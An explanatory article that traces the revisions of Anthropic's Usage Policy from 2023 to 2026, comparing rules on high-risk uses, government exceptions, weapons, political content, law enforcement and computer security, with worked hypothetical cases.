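# Anthropic's Usage Policy: The June 2024 and September 2025 Revisions

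## From the Acceptable Use Policy to the Usage Policy, 2023 to June 2024

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its Usage Policy sets out what people, businesses and governments may do with those models. The rules cover crimes such as fraud and child abuse, as well as uses that are often lawful, such as political campaigning, police work and hiring. Until 2024 Anthropic called the document its Acceptable Use Policy. The main rewrites since then date from June 2024, September 2025 and autumn 2026. The present version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

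### How the policy binds users

Anyone who opens a Claude account accepts Anthropic's terms of service, which include its usage policy. The February 3, 2024 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) included the Acceptable Use Policy in the user's contract with the company. The same rules can also apply to a business as an attachment to a contract. Thomson Reuters, the information company, has posted Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) on its website as "Exhibit F", in a copy marked "confidential".

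Training shapes what Claude tends to answer or refuse, while the policy governs how customers have agreed to use the model. A user can break the policy with an answer that Claude gave readily, because the breach may lie in how they use it afterwards. Anthropic's products also include real-time safeguards that can stop an output, but under the current edition of the *Usage Policy*, running into one "does not by itself indicate a violation".

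In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to send a warning, adjust the safety settings of a user's product, or suspend access. In the June 2024 text it announced monitoring by its Trust and Safety team and listed throttling, suspension and termination, but did not mention warnings. It continued to issue them, however. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), a post from that February, describes how automated systems look for misuse, the user or organization gets a warning, and in extreme cases Anthropic suspends the account after a human review meant to catch false positives. By October, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) reported that the company also modified prompts on its own website, audited how customers used its API (the interface through which developers build on Claude), and worked with Amazon and Google, whose cloud platforms also offer the models.

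Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in a year, including warnings. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland also allow the company to train its trust and safety team's models on flagged conversations, which can improve detection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) direct users who lose their accounts to a support page where they can appeal. Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for action. In June 2024 it would act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and it now acts if it suspects that a user may have done so.

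These measures cover only what passes through Anthropic's systems. Several of the duties described below concern what a customer does later, such as having a professional check an answer before a client sees it. Scanning prompts and outputs cannot confirm that the check took place, so Anthropic probably relies mostly on the customer's assurance for these duties.

### The version of September 2023

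Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect on September 15, 2023. Its first part applied to everyone and prohibited seven groups of content:

- abusive or fraudulent content
- child sexual exploitation or abuse
- deceptive or misleading content
- content on illegal or highly regulated goods and services
- psychologically or emotionally harmful content
- sexually explicit content
- violent, hateful or threatening content

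The headings only loosely described the rules under them. Weapons design and sports betting were under the same heading. The rule against tracking people without their consent was under deceptive content, next to fake reviews and plagiarism.

A second list applied only to businesses and ruled out seven uses: political campaigning and lobbying; covert tracking of individuals; social scoring (rating people on their trustworthiness or social behavior); parole and sentencing decisions; automated decisions about who gets credit; automated decisions about jobs and housing; and law enforcement, with some exceptions.

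Businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional in the field review the content before the consumer received it, a requirement that Anthropic calls human-in-the-loop. They also had to disclose their use of Anthropic's services to their customers. Any business whose customers dealt directly with Claude, through a chatbot for example, had to tell them that they were talking to an AI system.

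### The new name and the new structure

Anthropic announced the revision on Friday, May 10, 2024. This date comes from press coverage. Kowatek's *Anthropic now lets kids use its AI tech*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, dates the company's blog post to "Friday", and TechCrunch's article of the same title (2024) is dated May 10, a Friday. The new text took effect on June 6, so customers had just under four weeks to prepare.

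The new name was in use before the June 2024 text took effect. The European consumer terms that took effect on May 13 already referred to the "Usage Policy", with "Acceptable Use Policy" as an alternative, though later clauses used only the old name. The old name also appears in the first sentence of both the June 2024 text and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), and the consumer terms of October 2025 still incorporate "our Acceptable Use Policy". Readers can treat both names, and the abbreviation AUP, as referring to the same document.

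Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced the separate list of business bans with twelve Universal Usage Standards, which apply to every user. Seven of them clearly developed from the 2023 content groups: children's safety, violence and hate, weapons and illegal goods, psychological harm, misinformation, fraud, and sexual content. Two others, one on political campaigns and one on criminal justice, policing, censorship and surveillance, took over most of the old business bans. The remaining three cover critical infrastructure, privacy and identity, and abuse of Anthropic's own platform, such as evading a ban or "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into producing what its restrictions should prevent).

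After the prohibitions come the high-risk use case requirements, for seven areas:

- law
- healthcare
- insurance
- finance
- employment and housing
- academic testing, accreditation and admissions
- journalism that a business generates and publishes automatically

The two conditions from 2023, professional review and disclosure, apply to all seven high-risk categories. Anthropic requires review for advice or decisions that go to consumers or the public, and for decisions about an individual, but only encourages it for other output. The healthcare category excludes wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or exercise.

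A short final part of the policy requires customer-facing chatbots and products for minors to disclose that the user is dealing with AI. Organizations that serve minors must also follow separate guidelines, which list age verification as a possible safeguard. A new sentence in the introduction lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with certain government customers.

### The two texts rule by rule

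| Use | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated credit, hiring and housing decisions | Ban on businesses | Allowed with human review and disclosure |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Ban on businesses | Ban on all users |
| Law enforcement | Ban on businesses, with exceptions for US agencies | Ban on all users, with exceptions for agencies anywhere |
| Social scoring, parole and sentencing decisions | Ban on businesses | Ban on all users |
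| Sports betting | Ban on all users | No specific rule |
| Emotion recognition; inferring race or beliefs from biometric data | No specific rule | Ban on all users |
| Customer-facing chatbots | Disclosure | Disclosure |

The first row shows the largest loosening. In 2023 a lender could not let Claude decide who was creditworthy, even with safeguards. From June 2024 it could, if a qualified professional reviewed each decision before it became final and the lender disclosed the use of AI. How much this changed in practice depends on what "automated" meant in the 2023 text, which Anthropic did not define. If the term excluded decisions that a loan officer signed off on, Anthropic was partly setting conditions for something it had not banned.

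The rules on politics became stricter in two ways: the ban was extended to individuals, and its wording became broader. Anthropic had prohibited businesses from running "targeted campaigns" to influence votes and from political advocacy and lobbying. In 2024 it prohibited everyone from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, that would stop a student from getting help with an opinion piece in favor of a carbon tax. The extension to individuals was a smaller change than it looks, since Anthropic had written in February 2024 that it did not allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns, although the policy then in force applied that ban to businesses. The extension to any issue or position is harder to explain as a clarification, and Anthropic narrowed the ban in the September 2025 revision.

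Law enforcement agencies kept two exceptions, for back-office work and for analyzing data to find missing persons. The 2023 exceptions were open only to US agencies. The 2024 text removed that limit but narrowed the second exception. In 2023 it covered missing persons "and other applications", provided that they did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights. US agencies could have read that phrase very broadly, and in 2024 it became "other related applications".

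The 2024 surveillance standard merges two earlier rules. One barred everyone from tracking a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without consent. The other barred businesses from gathering information on individuals or groups in order to track them or report on their identity. The merged standard protects a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication", which leaves out behavior, and it drops the language about gathering information on groups. The new privacy standard partly covers these omissions by banning the collection of private information without permission. Facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management stayed on the list of prohibited examples throughout.

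Anthropic also revised the weapons rule. In 2023 users could not "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons. The 2024 version added producing and modifying them but dropped "utilize." This removed the most direct rule against using weapons, though the standard on violence still prohibited facilitating any violent act against people or property.

The policy dropped its ban on sports betting but kept its general ban on illegal activity, so the change applied only to lawful betting. Most of the other edits were additions, including bans on censoring content for a government, spreading false health information, promoting payday loans that exploit vulnerable people, and encouraging unhealthy body standards.

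### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a firm receives 400 applications and wants to interview 40 people. Claude scores every résumé, and the firm's software sends a rejection to the bottom 360. The 2023 policy prohibited this as an automated decision about employability, even if the firm told the applicants about it.

A second firm asks Claude only to summarize each résumé, and a recruiter reads the summaries and decides. In 2023, that firm would have had a good argument that its decisions were not automated. It also would have had no duty to tell anyone it used Claude, because the disclosure rule for professional advice covered only law, medicine and finance, and the chatbot rule applied only where outsiders dealt with Claude directly.

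The June 2024 text names "resume screening" and "hiring tools" as high-risk, which very likely covers both firms. The revision loosens the rules for the first, more automated firm, which can now go ahead if a qualified person reviews its decisions before they are final. Each rejection is a decision about an individual, so on a strict reading someone has to review the 360 rejected applicants as well as the other 40, which would remove much of the labor saving. The revision tightens the rules for the second, more cautious firm, which already has a human reviewer but now also has a duty to disclose.

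It is less clear whom the firms must tell. Anthropic required disclosure to "customers or end users", and a job applicant is not clearly either one. A company that sells screening software could inform its customer, the employer, and argue that this was enough. In the 2026 version, Anthropic closed this gap by requiring firms to tell the person the decision is about.

### How Anthropic described the changes

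Anthropic's support article *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* summarized the revision for users in three points. Anthropic had restructured the policy to give more detail about the people and organizations it covered, separated out some high-risk uses that carry additional requirements, and added disclosure requirements.

The first point is accurate but omits that whole bans had been extended from businesses to everyone. The second is the most misleading, because a reader would think Anthropic had added requirements to uses it already allowed. For automated credit, hiring and housing decisions, the requirements replaced a ban. On the third point, businesses had been required to make a disclosure to their chatbot users since September 2023. The new parts were the rule for products serving minors and the extension of the older disclosure requirement from three kinds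 of advice to seven areas. The article also omits the wider political ban, the end of the US limit on the police exceptions, the betting rule and the sentence on government customers.

Anthropic's May 10 blog post covered more. According to Plushcap, a site that catalogs company blogs, it ran to 685 words and discussed the political prohibitions, the high-risk requirements, privacy protections against biometric analysis, and access for minors through other companies' products. Website Planet's *Anthropic Defines Rules for Kids To Use Its AI* adds that the policy no longer distinguished between individual and business users, and that Anthropic had not previously let customers open its models to anyone under 18. Neither account mentions that automated credit, hiring and housing decisions had become permissible. Both are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that the post left this out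 too.

Anthropic's description of the changes to its policies on politics shifted during 2024. In a May 28 update to its February post, Anthropic wrote that the revision gave "greater clarity" on what counted as lobbying and campaigning, and in October it again described the change as a clarification. In December it wrote that it had "expanded" the policies in May, which better fits the wording of the old and new texts.

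## Different terms for government agencies, from June 2024

Anthropic can release a government agency from parts of the Usage Policy by signing a contract with it. The government exceptions clause, which allows this, is a sentence in the policy's introduction, and its wording is the same in the current version. Anthropic announced the first exceptions in June 2024, for foreign intelligence work.

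### The government exceptions clause

Anthropic offers "certain governmental customers" exceptions to its usage policy. It does not restrict these customers to US or intelligence agencies, so a city police force or another country's army could in principle qualify. The policy contains no criteria for choosing customers, but Anthropic has published at least one elsewhere. According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a TechCrunch story from November 7, 2024, Anthropic would consider "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue". A critic who reposted the story called this criterion lip service unless Anthropic had a proven way to judge that willingness.

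The contract fits the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", meaning its job and the powers the law gives it. For example, a tax office should not get permission to analyze intercepted phone calls. This limit is weak for an agency with wide powers. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that US agencies may legally conduct both mass and targeted surveillance of foreigners in their own countries. Requiring legal authority therefore rules out little of what these agencies might want to do abroad.

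Anthropic must also find that the contract's restrictions, together with "applicable safeguards", are "adequate to mitigate" the harms that the policy addresses. Mitigating a harm can mean reducing it without eliminating it. Anthropic does not define the safeguards, which might be technical filters, audits or an agency's own lawyers. Anthropic alone decides whether they suffice, and the policy does not require it to consult an outside body or publish its decision. No agency has a right to an exception.

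Under the clause, Anthropic could agree to lift any prohibition in the policy, including those on weapons and surveillance, if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. Any firmer limit has to come from the contracts or from Anthropic's other commitments.

It is unclear whether the clause was in the text Anthropic first posted in May 2024. The archived policy contains it under the effective date of June 6, but Anthropic could have edited the page later without changing the date. The summary Anthropic wrote for users doesn't mention the clause, but it leaves out other things too, so this proves little. In an online discussion of the June announcement, one reader noticed that a help-center page with nearly the same sentence was labeled "Updated today", and guessed that Anthropic had only just changed the policy. The label applied to the help page, not the policy, so it is weak evidence that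 the clause was added later.

### The announcement of June 26, 2024

In *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (2024), Anthropic announced that US intelligence agencies could get its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models through a dedicated Amazon marketplace. It also made them available on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work. Most of the uses Anthropic suggested, such as reviewing documents and improving services for citizens, needed no exception to the usage policy.

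The exceptions were for "carefully selected government agencies", which could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic gave three examples:

- combating human trafficking
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns
- warning of potential military activities, so that diplomats have time to prevent them

The trafficking example overlaps with the general policy's exception for finding missing persons. The other two go further; finding a sabotage network, for example, usually means following people's movements and messages without their consent, which the general policy bans. The word "analysis" also sets a limit, because it does not obviously cover collecting the information or acting on it.

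Anthropic wrote that all other restrictions remained, "including" those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It did not name domestic surveillance, but this probably made no difference at the time, because the list was not exhaustive and the exceptions covered only foreign intelligence. The reference to the "use" of weapons is odder, since the weapons rule no longer mentioned using them.

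### The limit to ASL-2 models

Anthropic added that the arrangement applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2. These levels are tiers of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, with higher levels for models it judges more dangerous. The limit had no practical effect until May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the company's first Level 3 protections. *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) explains that these protections were meant to make the model harder to jailbreak and less useful for developing weapons of mass destruction.

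By November 2024 Anthropic was also describing the limit without the level numbers. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that the exceptions did not cover models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic had used nearly the same phrases to define Level 3.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to the limit, and the sentence stating it is still in the June 2024 post. In practice the limit has almost certainly lapsed. *US Intelligence Agencies Secure Contract with Anthropic AI Amid Controversy* (Miller, 2026) reports that a classified contract gives intelligence agencies, particularly the National Security Agency (NSA), access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is far more capable than Claude Opus 4. The contract reportedly bars them from using it on data about US citizens. The report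 is short and comes from an investment site, so its details should be treated with some caution. Anthropic may have replaced the limit with other conditions, but it has not said so publicly.

### The dispute over "for example"

Anthropic explains the exceptions in a help-center article, "Exceptions to our Usage Policy", which its *Safeguards* page still listed in November 2026. Forum users quoted the article in early 2026. The version they quoted repeats the four restrictions from the announcement and adds a fifth, on domestic surveillance. The TechCrunch story shows that the fifth was there by November 7, 2024, so Anthropic either included it from the start or added it within about four months of the announcement. Because of that date, it could not have been a response to the public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

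The passage begins, "For example, with carefully selected government entities, we may allow foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic then writes that all other use restrictions remain, including five it names. Users on an online forum disagreed about how far this promise reaches. Some thought the five bans hold under every exception, so no agency could get permission to run a disinformation campaign. Others replied that "for example" introduces only one kind of agreement, so Anthropic has said what remains prohibited when it allows foreign intelligence analysis, but not what it might allow in a different contract.

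The wording supports the skeptics. "All other" restrictions means all those except the one relaxed in the example, so the promise is tied to the example. The June announcement was firmer. It used "for example" to introduce the whole "set of contractual exceptions" as one way Anthropic was adapting its agreements, and the remaining restrictions applied to the whole set. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft even state that "for example" is "not limiting". That rule governs only those terms, but it shows that Anthropic's lawyers know the phrase is open-ended.

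Anthropic's intent is a separate question. If it were secretly allowing disinformation campaigns, it would be taking a considerable risk by publishing a list that appears to rule them out. Its later conduct also supports the stricter reading on two points, since it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its lawsuit, as quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said its policy "has always conveyed" its opposition to both. One skeptic instead took the refusals to mean that Anthropic might be willing to trade away any restriction it had not called a red line. Another user replied that refusing two things does not imply accepting everything else, which seems right.

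The contracts would settle the question, but Anthropic has not published them. Outsiders do not know how many exceptions exist, whether any go beyond foreign intelligence, or how the contracts define "domestic surveillance". One forum user suggested that Anthropic could end the argument by promising to publish every exception it makes. Some details may become public anyway because, as Anthropic acknowledges in its federal terms, the Freedom of Information Act can require federal agencies to release contract information. Agencies are much less likely to release details of classified contracts.

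### Two hypothetical tasks

Suppose an intelligence agency believes that a foreign network plans to cut undersea cables. Its analysts give Claude intercepted messages and ship positions, and ask who is giving the orders and where the ships will go next. Anthropic bans ordinary customers from doing this. In 2024 an agency might have argued that studying messages it already held was not "tracking", but the ban now expressly includes "analysis of previously collected data". An agency with the foreign intelligence exception could go ahead, since Anthropic gives identifying sabotage campaigns as an example of what the exception allows. If its contract kept the weapons restriction, the agency could not ask Claude to choose targets for a strike on the ships. Whether it could use Claude to hack their navigation systems is less clear, because it could argue that a lawful operation against saboteurs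 is not "malicious".

Suppose a domestic security agency wants Claude to search phone location data and social media posts from a protest in its own country, to identify the organizers and predict where they will gather next. The general ban applies, and the foreign intelligence exception does not cover this work. But the agency might be acting within its legal powers, perhaps because it bought the location data from a broker, and the government exceptions clause would then let Anthropic agree to the work if it thought the safeguards adequate. The promise in the help-center article may prevent this. If the five bans hold under every exception, no agency can get this permission. If they describe only one kind of agreement, Anthropic could grant it in another, and the protesters might never find out.

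Real cases can fall between these two. Protesters may have foreign funding, which an agency could investigate as covert influence. Foreign intelligence collection also picks up information about Americans, as Scott points out in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*. According to The Spokesman-Review, which cites the New York Times, Anthropic agreed that the NSA could use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but balked at a request about unclassified data. Scott quotes the Times describing that data as commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic seems to have accepted some exposure to Americans' data as part of foreign intelligence, but refused to analyze data about Americans in bulk.

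### How government access grew up to August 2025

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Palantir, a data analytics company with many defense and intelligence customers, to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reports that Claude would run on a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6, which can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Scientific American writes that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

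Palantir supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a partnership contract, according to *The Cost of Conscience* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, but the government exceptions clause refers only to contracts with government customers. An Anthropic employee wrote on the forum that they had checked internally and that the terms of the June announcement still applied to the Palantir partnership. Another user replied that very few employees had probably seen the contracts.

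Monitoring is also harder in this arrangement. The critic who reposted the TechCrunch story objected that Anthropic could not guarantee how agencies used Claude on Amazon hardware it did not control and could not inspect. Anthropic's federal terms partly support this objection, since Anthropic has no technical access to customers' content when they use Claude through Amazon's or Google's ordinary cloud services. Anthropic may have negotiated more oversight for classified systems. Otherwise, it has to rely largely on what agencies and partners tell it, although the federal terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about their use.

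Government access to Claude widened quickly in the summer of 2025. In June Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a service it developed specifically for the intelligence community, according to a company representative cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. The service has a "High" authorization under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, so agencies can use it for sensitive work. In July the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. By then Claude models were in some cases the only ones cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's GovCloud, according to officials cited in *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*, a repost of an Ars Technica story.

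Many of these customers probably needed no exception. Anthropic attached the ordinary June 2024 policy to its terms for agencies that bought through Carahsoft, and an agency that wanted additional rights had to negotiate a written addendum. These agencies still had more protection than other customers. Anthropic promised to keep performing the contract while a legal claim under it was pending, although it could suspend or terminate access for a breach where federal law allowed. It also agreed that new versions of the Usage Policy would generally not apply to an agency's current order unless the agency bought more services or a change in the law required the update. An agency that ordered Claude on these terms in the summer of 2025 could therefore continue under the June 2024 rules after Anthropic replaced them that September.

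## The September 2025 revision and what became of it

Anthropic announced its next revision on August 15, 2025, a month before it took effect on September 15. The stated goal was "greater clarity and detail". The announcement summarized "some of the changes" under four headings: cybersecurity and agentic use (where a model acts through tools, browsers or code instead of only answering in text), political content, law enforcement, and consumer-facing high-risk uses. The summary left out the rewritten weapons rule.

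Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts fourteen Universal Usage Standards in the new text, two more than in June 2024. One addition was a section on computer security, and the other probably came from splitting the old standard on weapons and illegal goods. Rijo also lists a version that took effect on June 26, 2024, the day Anthropic announced its exceptions for intelligence agencies. This suggests Anthropic amended the policy that day, perhaps to add the government exceptions clause.

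### Computer security and agents

The June 2024 policy dealt with hacking in two clauses of its privacy standard. Anthropic told users not to "compromise security or gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks", and not to violate the "security, integrity, or availability" of any system or device. Neither clause had an exception for security professionals. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and find weak points. These testers have permission, so their access is not "unauthorized", but they do compromise the network's security, and the first clause prohibited that without mentioning permission.

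In 2025 Anthropic gave the subject its own section, on "malicious computer, network, and infrastructure compromise activities". The two old clauses no longer appear in the copy of the 2025 privacy rules at ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic said it added the section because agents had become much more capable. It had released Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer, and it was concerned about malware, cyberattacks and large-scale abuse. It said it still supported work that strengthens security, such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

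The section remains in the version of November 12, 2026, where Anthropic lists eight kinds of prohibited activity, from exploiting vulnerabilities to creating ransomware. It now explicitly exempts security research, testing and tool development. To qualify, the user must own or operate the system, have the owner's authorization, or be working within a bug bounty program or disclosure policy, through which organizations invite outsiders to report flaws.

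The exemption matters most for malware and denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a server with traffic), because the clauses on these do not mention authorization. A tester can have Claude write imitation ransomware for a client that has agreed to the exercise. A volunteer who probes a hospital's website uninvited, meaning only to report what they find, still breaks the policy unless the hospital has published terms that allow it. Claude's real-time safeguards may block even an authorized tester's work, so Anthropic lets such users apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program.

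Anthropic published a help article on agents alongside the 2025 policy. In the version archived that December, Anthropic gave examples of prohibited uses under four headings: surveillance and data collection, harmful content, scaled abuse, and unauthorized access to systems. Many apply familiar bans, such as the one on installing malware, to agents. Others describe abuse that works mainly when software can repeat an action thousands of times, such as flooding crisis helplines, skewing online polls or filing abuse reports against people in bulk.

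Anthropic said the article supplemented the policy and did not replace it, which matters where the two differ. The article bars agents from tracking people "without notification or consent", so a company might argue that notice is enough. The policy's tracking rule required consent in June 2024 and requires it now.

In 2026 Anthropic moved some of this guidance into the policy, including the examples of websites that mimic legitimate ones and of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the industry's term for fake accounts that work together. It also made users responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". A marketer whose agent opens 500 fake accounts is therefore responsible for the breach, even if nobody asked for the accounts.

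### Weapons

The June 2024 weapons rule was a single clause. Anthropic prohibited users from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* reproduces the 2025 wording, captured in March 2026, which has four prohibitions:

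- producing, modifying, designing or "illegally" acquiring weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other harmful systems
- developing ways to weaponize materials and deliver weapons
- getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors (the ingredients)
- developing high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) or their precursors, including changes that help them evade detection or medical countermeasures

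The Verge found the new wording by comparing the two texts. Anthropic's announcement gave no reason for it. *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* mentions Claude Opus 4's Level 3 protections as background. A connection is plausible, since the protections and the new wording concern the same kinds of weapons.

Naming CBRN weapons added less than it seems to, because the old clause already covered anything designed to kill people, such as a nerve agent. The additions matter more in borderline cases. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, and a user could have argued in 2024 that they were not "designed to cause harm". The new clause on high-yield explosives also lacks that qualification, so read literally, it applies to a company that makes blasting charges for quarries.

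The 2025 revision dropped the ban on marketing and distributing weapons. Its clauses cover acquiring weapons illegally but do not mention selling them, so a licensed gun shop that used Claude to write its catalog would have broken the 2024 weapons rule but not the 2025 one. Illegal sales presumably remained prohibited under the general ban on illegal activity. This reading relies on a third party's copy of the text, but it fits the 2026 version, which prohibits weapons sales only when they are illegal.

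### Political content

In 2024 Anthropic had banned promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, as well as lobbying officials, even when the content was honest. In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it had considered a broad ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. Users had told it the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

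The 2025 standard was titled "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities". Anthropic now prohibited lobbying only if it relied on false or fabricated information, so a charity could use Claude to write to a legislator about school meals. Other clauses banned fake political movements, deceptive images or recordings of politicians, false information about voting, and attempts to suppress turnout.

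The table applies the three texts to three requests from a campaign.

| Request | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest op-ed for a ballot measure | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Messages tailored to individual voters' profiles | Prohibited | Prohibited by name | No specific ban; depends on the data and the content |
| Mass automated calls to voters that hide their origin | Prohibited | Prohibited by name | Prohibited by name |

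Since 2025, whether the op-ed is allowed has depended on whether it deceives anyone. If a property developer secretly pays for a piece that runs under a local teacher's name, the 2026 ban on concealing sponsorship applies. The 2026 text also prohibits submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", which could apply to an honest author who sends a draft written by Claude to a newspaper that doesn't accept such drafts.

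In 2024, the ban on political promotion covered tailored messages. The 2025 text specifically banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo reports that Anthropic removed this clause in 2026.

What remains prohibited depends largely on where the profiles come from. The 2026 policy doesn't clearly prohibit a campaign from basing truthful messages on ages and party registrations from a public voter file. Monitoring what voters post and whom they associate with probably violates the ban on tracking people's online activities and associations without consent. A new privacy clause on compiling personal profiles adds little, because it applies only when the profiles go to third parties and further some other prohibited use, and voter targeting is no longer prohibited.

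The 2024 text had no specific rule on automated calls, but its bans on political promotion and on passing off Claude's output as human would both have applied. Anthropic named the practice directly in the 2025 and 2026 texts. The rules have loosened for calls that openly announce an AI voice. In 2024 these were banned as political promotion. In 2025 their status was uncertain, because Anthropic banned "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity" without explaining what that meant. The 2026 text omits the phrase, so Anthropic's policy now allows campaigns to make such calls, though local law may still forbid them.

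Anthropic presented most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. That fairly describes much of the new section on deceptive campaigns, which brings together rules on fake accounts, fake news sites and hidden sponsorship previously scattered across the policy. The section applies to commercial as well as political deception, and covers building the tools for such campaigns. The ban on planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use is harder to find in the earlier rules, and Rijo treats it as new. Anthropic also dropped the ban on voter targeting, which was a substantive change.

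Press accounts of the 2026 election rules differed. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, wrote that Anthropic was tightening them ahead of the US midterms, while Rijo emphasized the end of the targeting ban. The new version contains both changes, but it took effect nine days after the vote, so neither affected the midterm campaign.

These rules may affect few ordinary users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week while the 2025 rules were in force. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the election rules, or roughly five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. The figures appear to describe Claude.ai, the consumer app. A firm that sends tailored messages to thousands of voters would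 more likely build its own software on Anthropic's API, so the sample is weak evidence of how often campaigns try this.

### Law enforcement

Anthropic wrote that its new language on law enforcement "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". It said it rewrote the language because the exceptions to the 2024 ban, for back-office work, missing persons and "other related applications", had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted.

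In 2025 Anthropic removed the list of exceptions. Gizmodo quotes the section's new title, which refers to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes" where the old one had "Law Enforcement". The word "Prohibited" implies that other law enforcement purposes are allowed. If so, Anthropic had reversed the default, and the police could use Claude unless a specific ban applied.

A detective investigating fraud might ask Claude to find suspicious transfers in a company's accounts. In 2024 the detective could have asked Claude to summarize the documents, since Anthropic listed summarization as back-office work. The rule most likely prohibited searching them for evidence of a crime, because that went beyond summarization and didn't concern missing persons. Anthropic's 2025 announcement referred to "back-office and analytical use cases that were already permitted", without tying the analysis to missing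 persons. The request involves no surveillance or biometric monitoring, so the detective could reasonably have concluded that it was now acceptable.

Anthropic's statement is therefore doubtful for ordinary police analysis, though it seems right about the main restrictions, which cover surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. It would be fully accurate if Anthropic had always read "other related applications" generously, but police forces could not have known that from the 2024 text.

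### High-risk uses

In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the high-risk use case requirements apply "specifically when models' outputs are consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. It said it was clarifying this because more companies were using Claude.

The 2024 text only partly supports that description. Anthropic had already exempted most output for other businesses from human-in-the-loop review, but not from disclosure, so a law firm that used Claude to advise another company had to disclose that use until September 2025.

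The new limit also left a possible gap for decisions about individuals. A company might sell banks a tool in which Claude rates borrowers. The bank's software accepts or rejects each loan based on the rating, and the borrower sees only the result. Under the 2024 policy, a professional had to review this decision because it was about an individual. Under the 2025 policy, the company could argue that its customer was a business and that no consumer saw the model's output. Anthropic probably did not intend this gap, since it still named financial and employment uses among those that needed safeguards.

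The consumer-facing limit lasted until November 2026. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in one of eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The credit area includes producing credit scores for lending decisions, so the company in the example can no longer rely on its argument. Automatically published media content, which was a high-risk use in 2024 and 2025, is no longer on the list.

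Anthropic also describes the human reviewer's job in more detail. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, hold a license where the law requires one, and have the authority to change the recommendation. The disclosure now goes to the person who receives the advice or whom the decision concerns, and it does not have to name Claude.

These duties do not apply to general information, to explaining a diagnosis that a doctor has already given, or to applying a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgment. Internal research and summaries are also exempt if they are not themselves the final recommendation. The 2024 text seemed to require a recruiter who had Claude summarize résumés and then decided alone to disclose this. The recruiter probably no longer has to, unless the summaries amount to screening or ranking the candidates.

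Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person, such as an insurer paying a claim in full or an agency granting a benefit. A partial payment does not qualify. Loan approvals are not exempt, so a lender needs a reviewer for the applicants it accepts as well as those it rejects.

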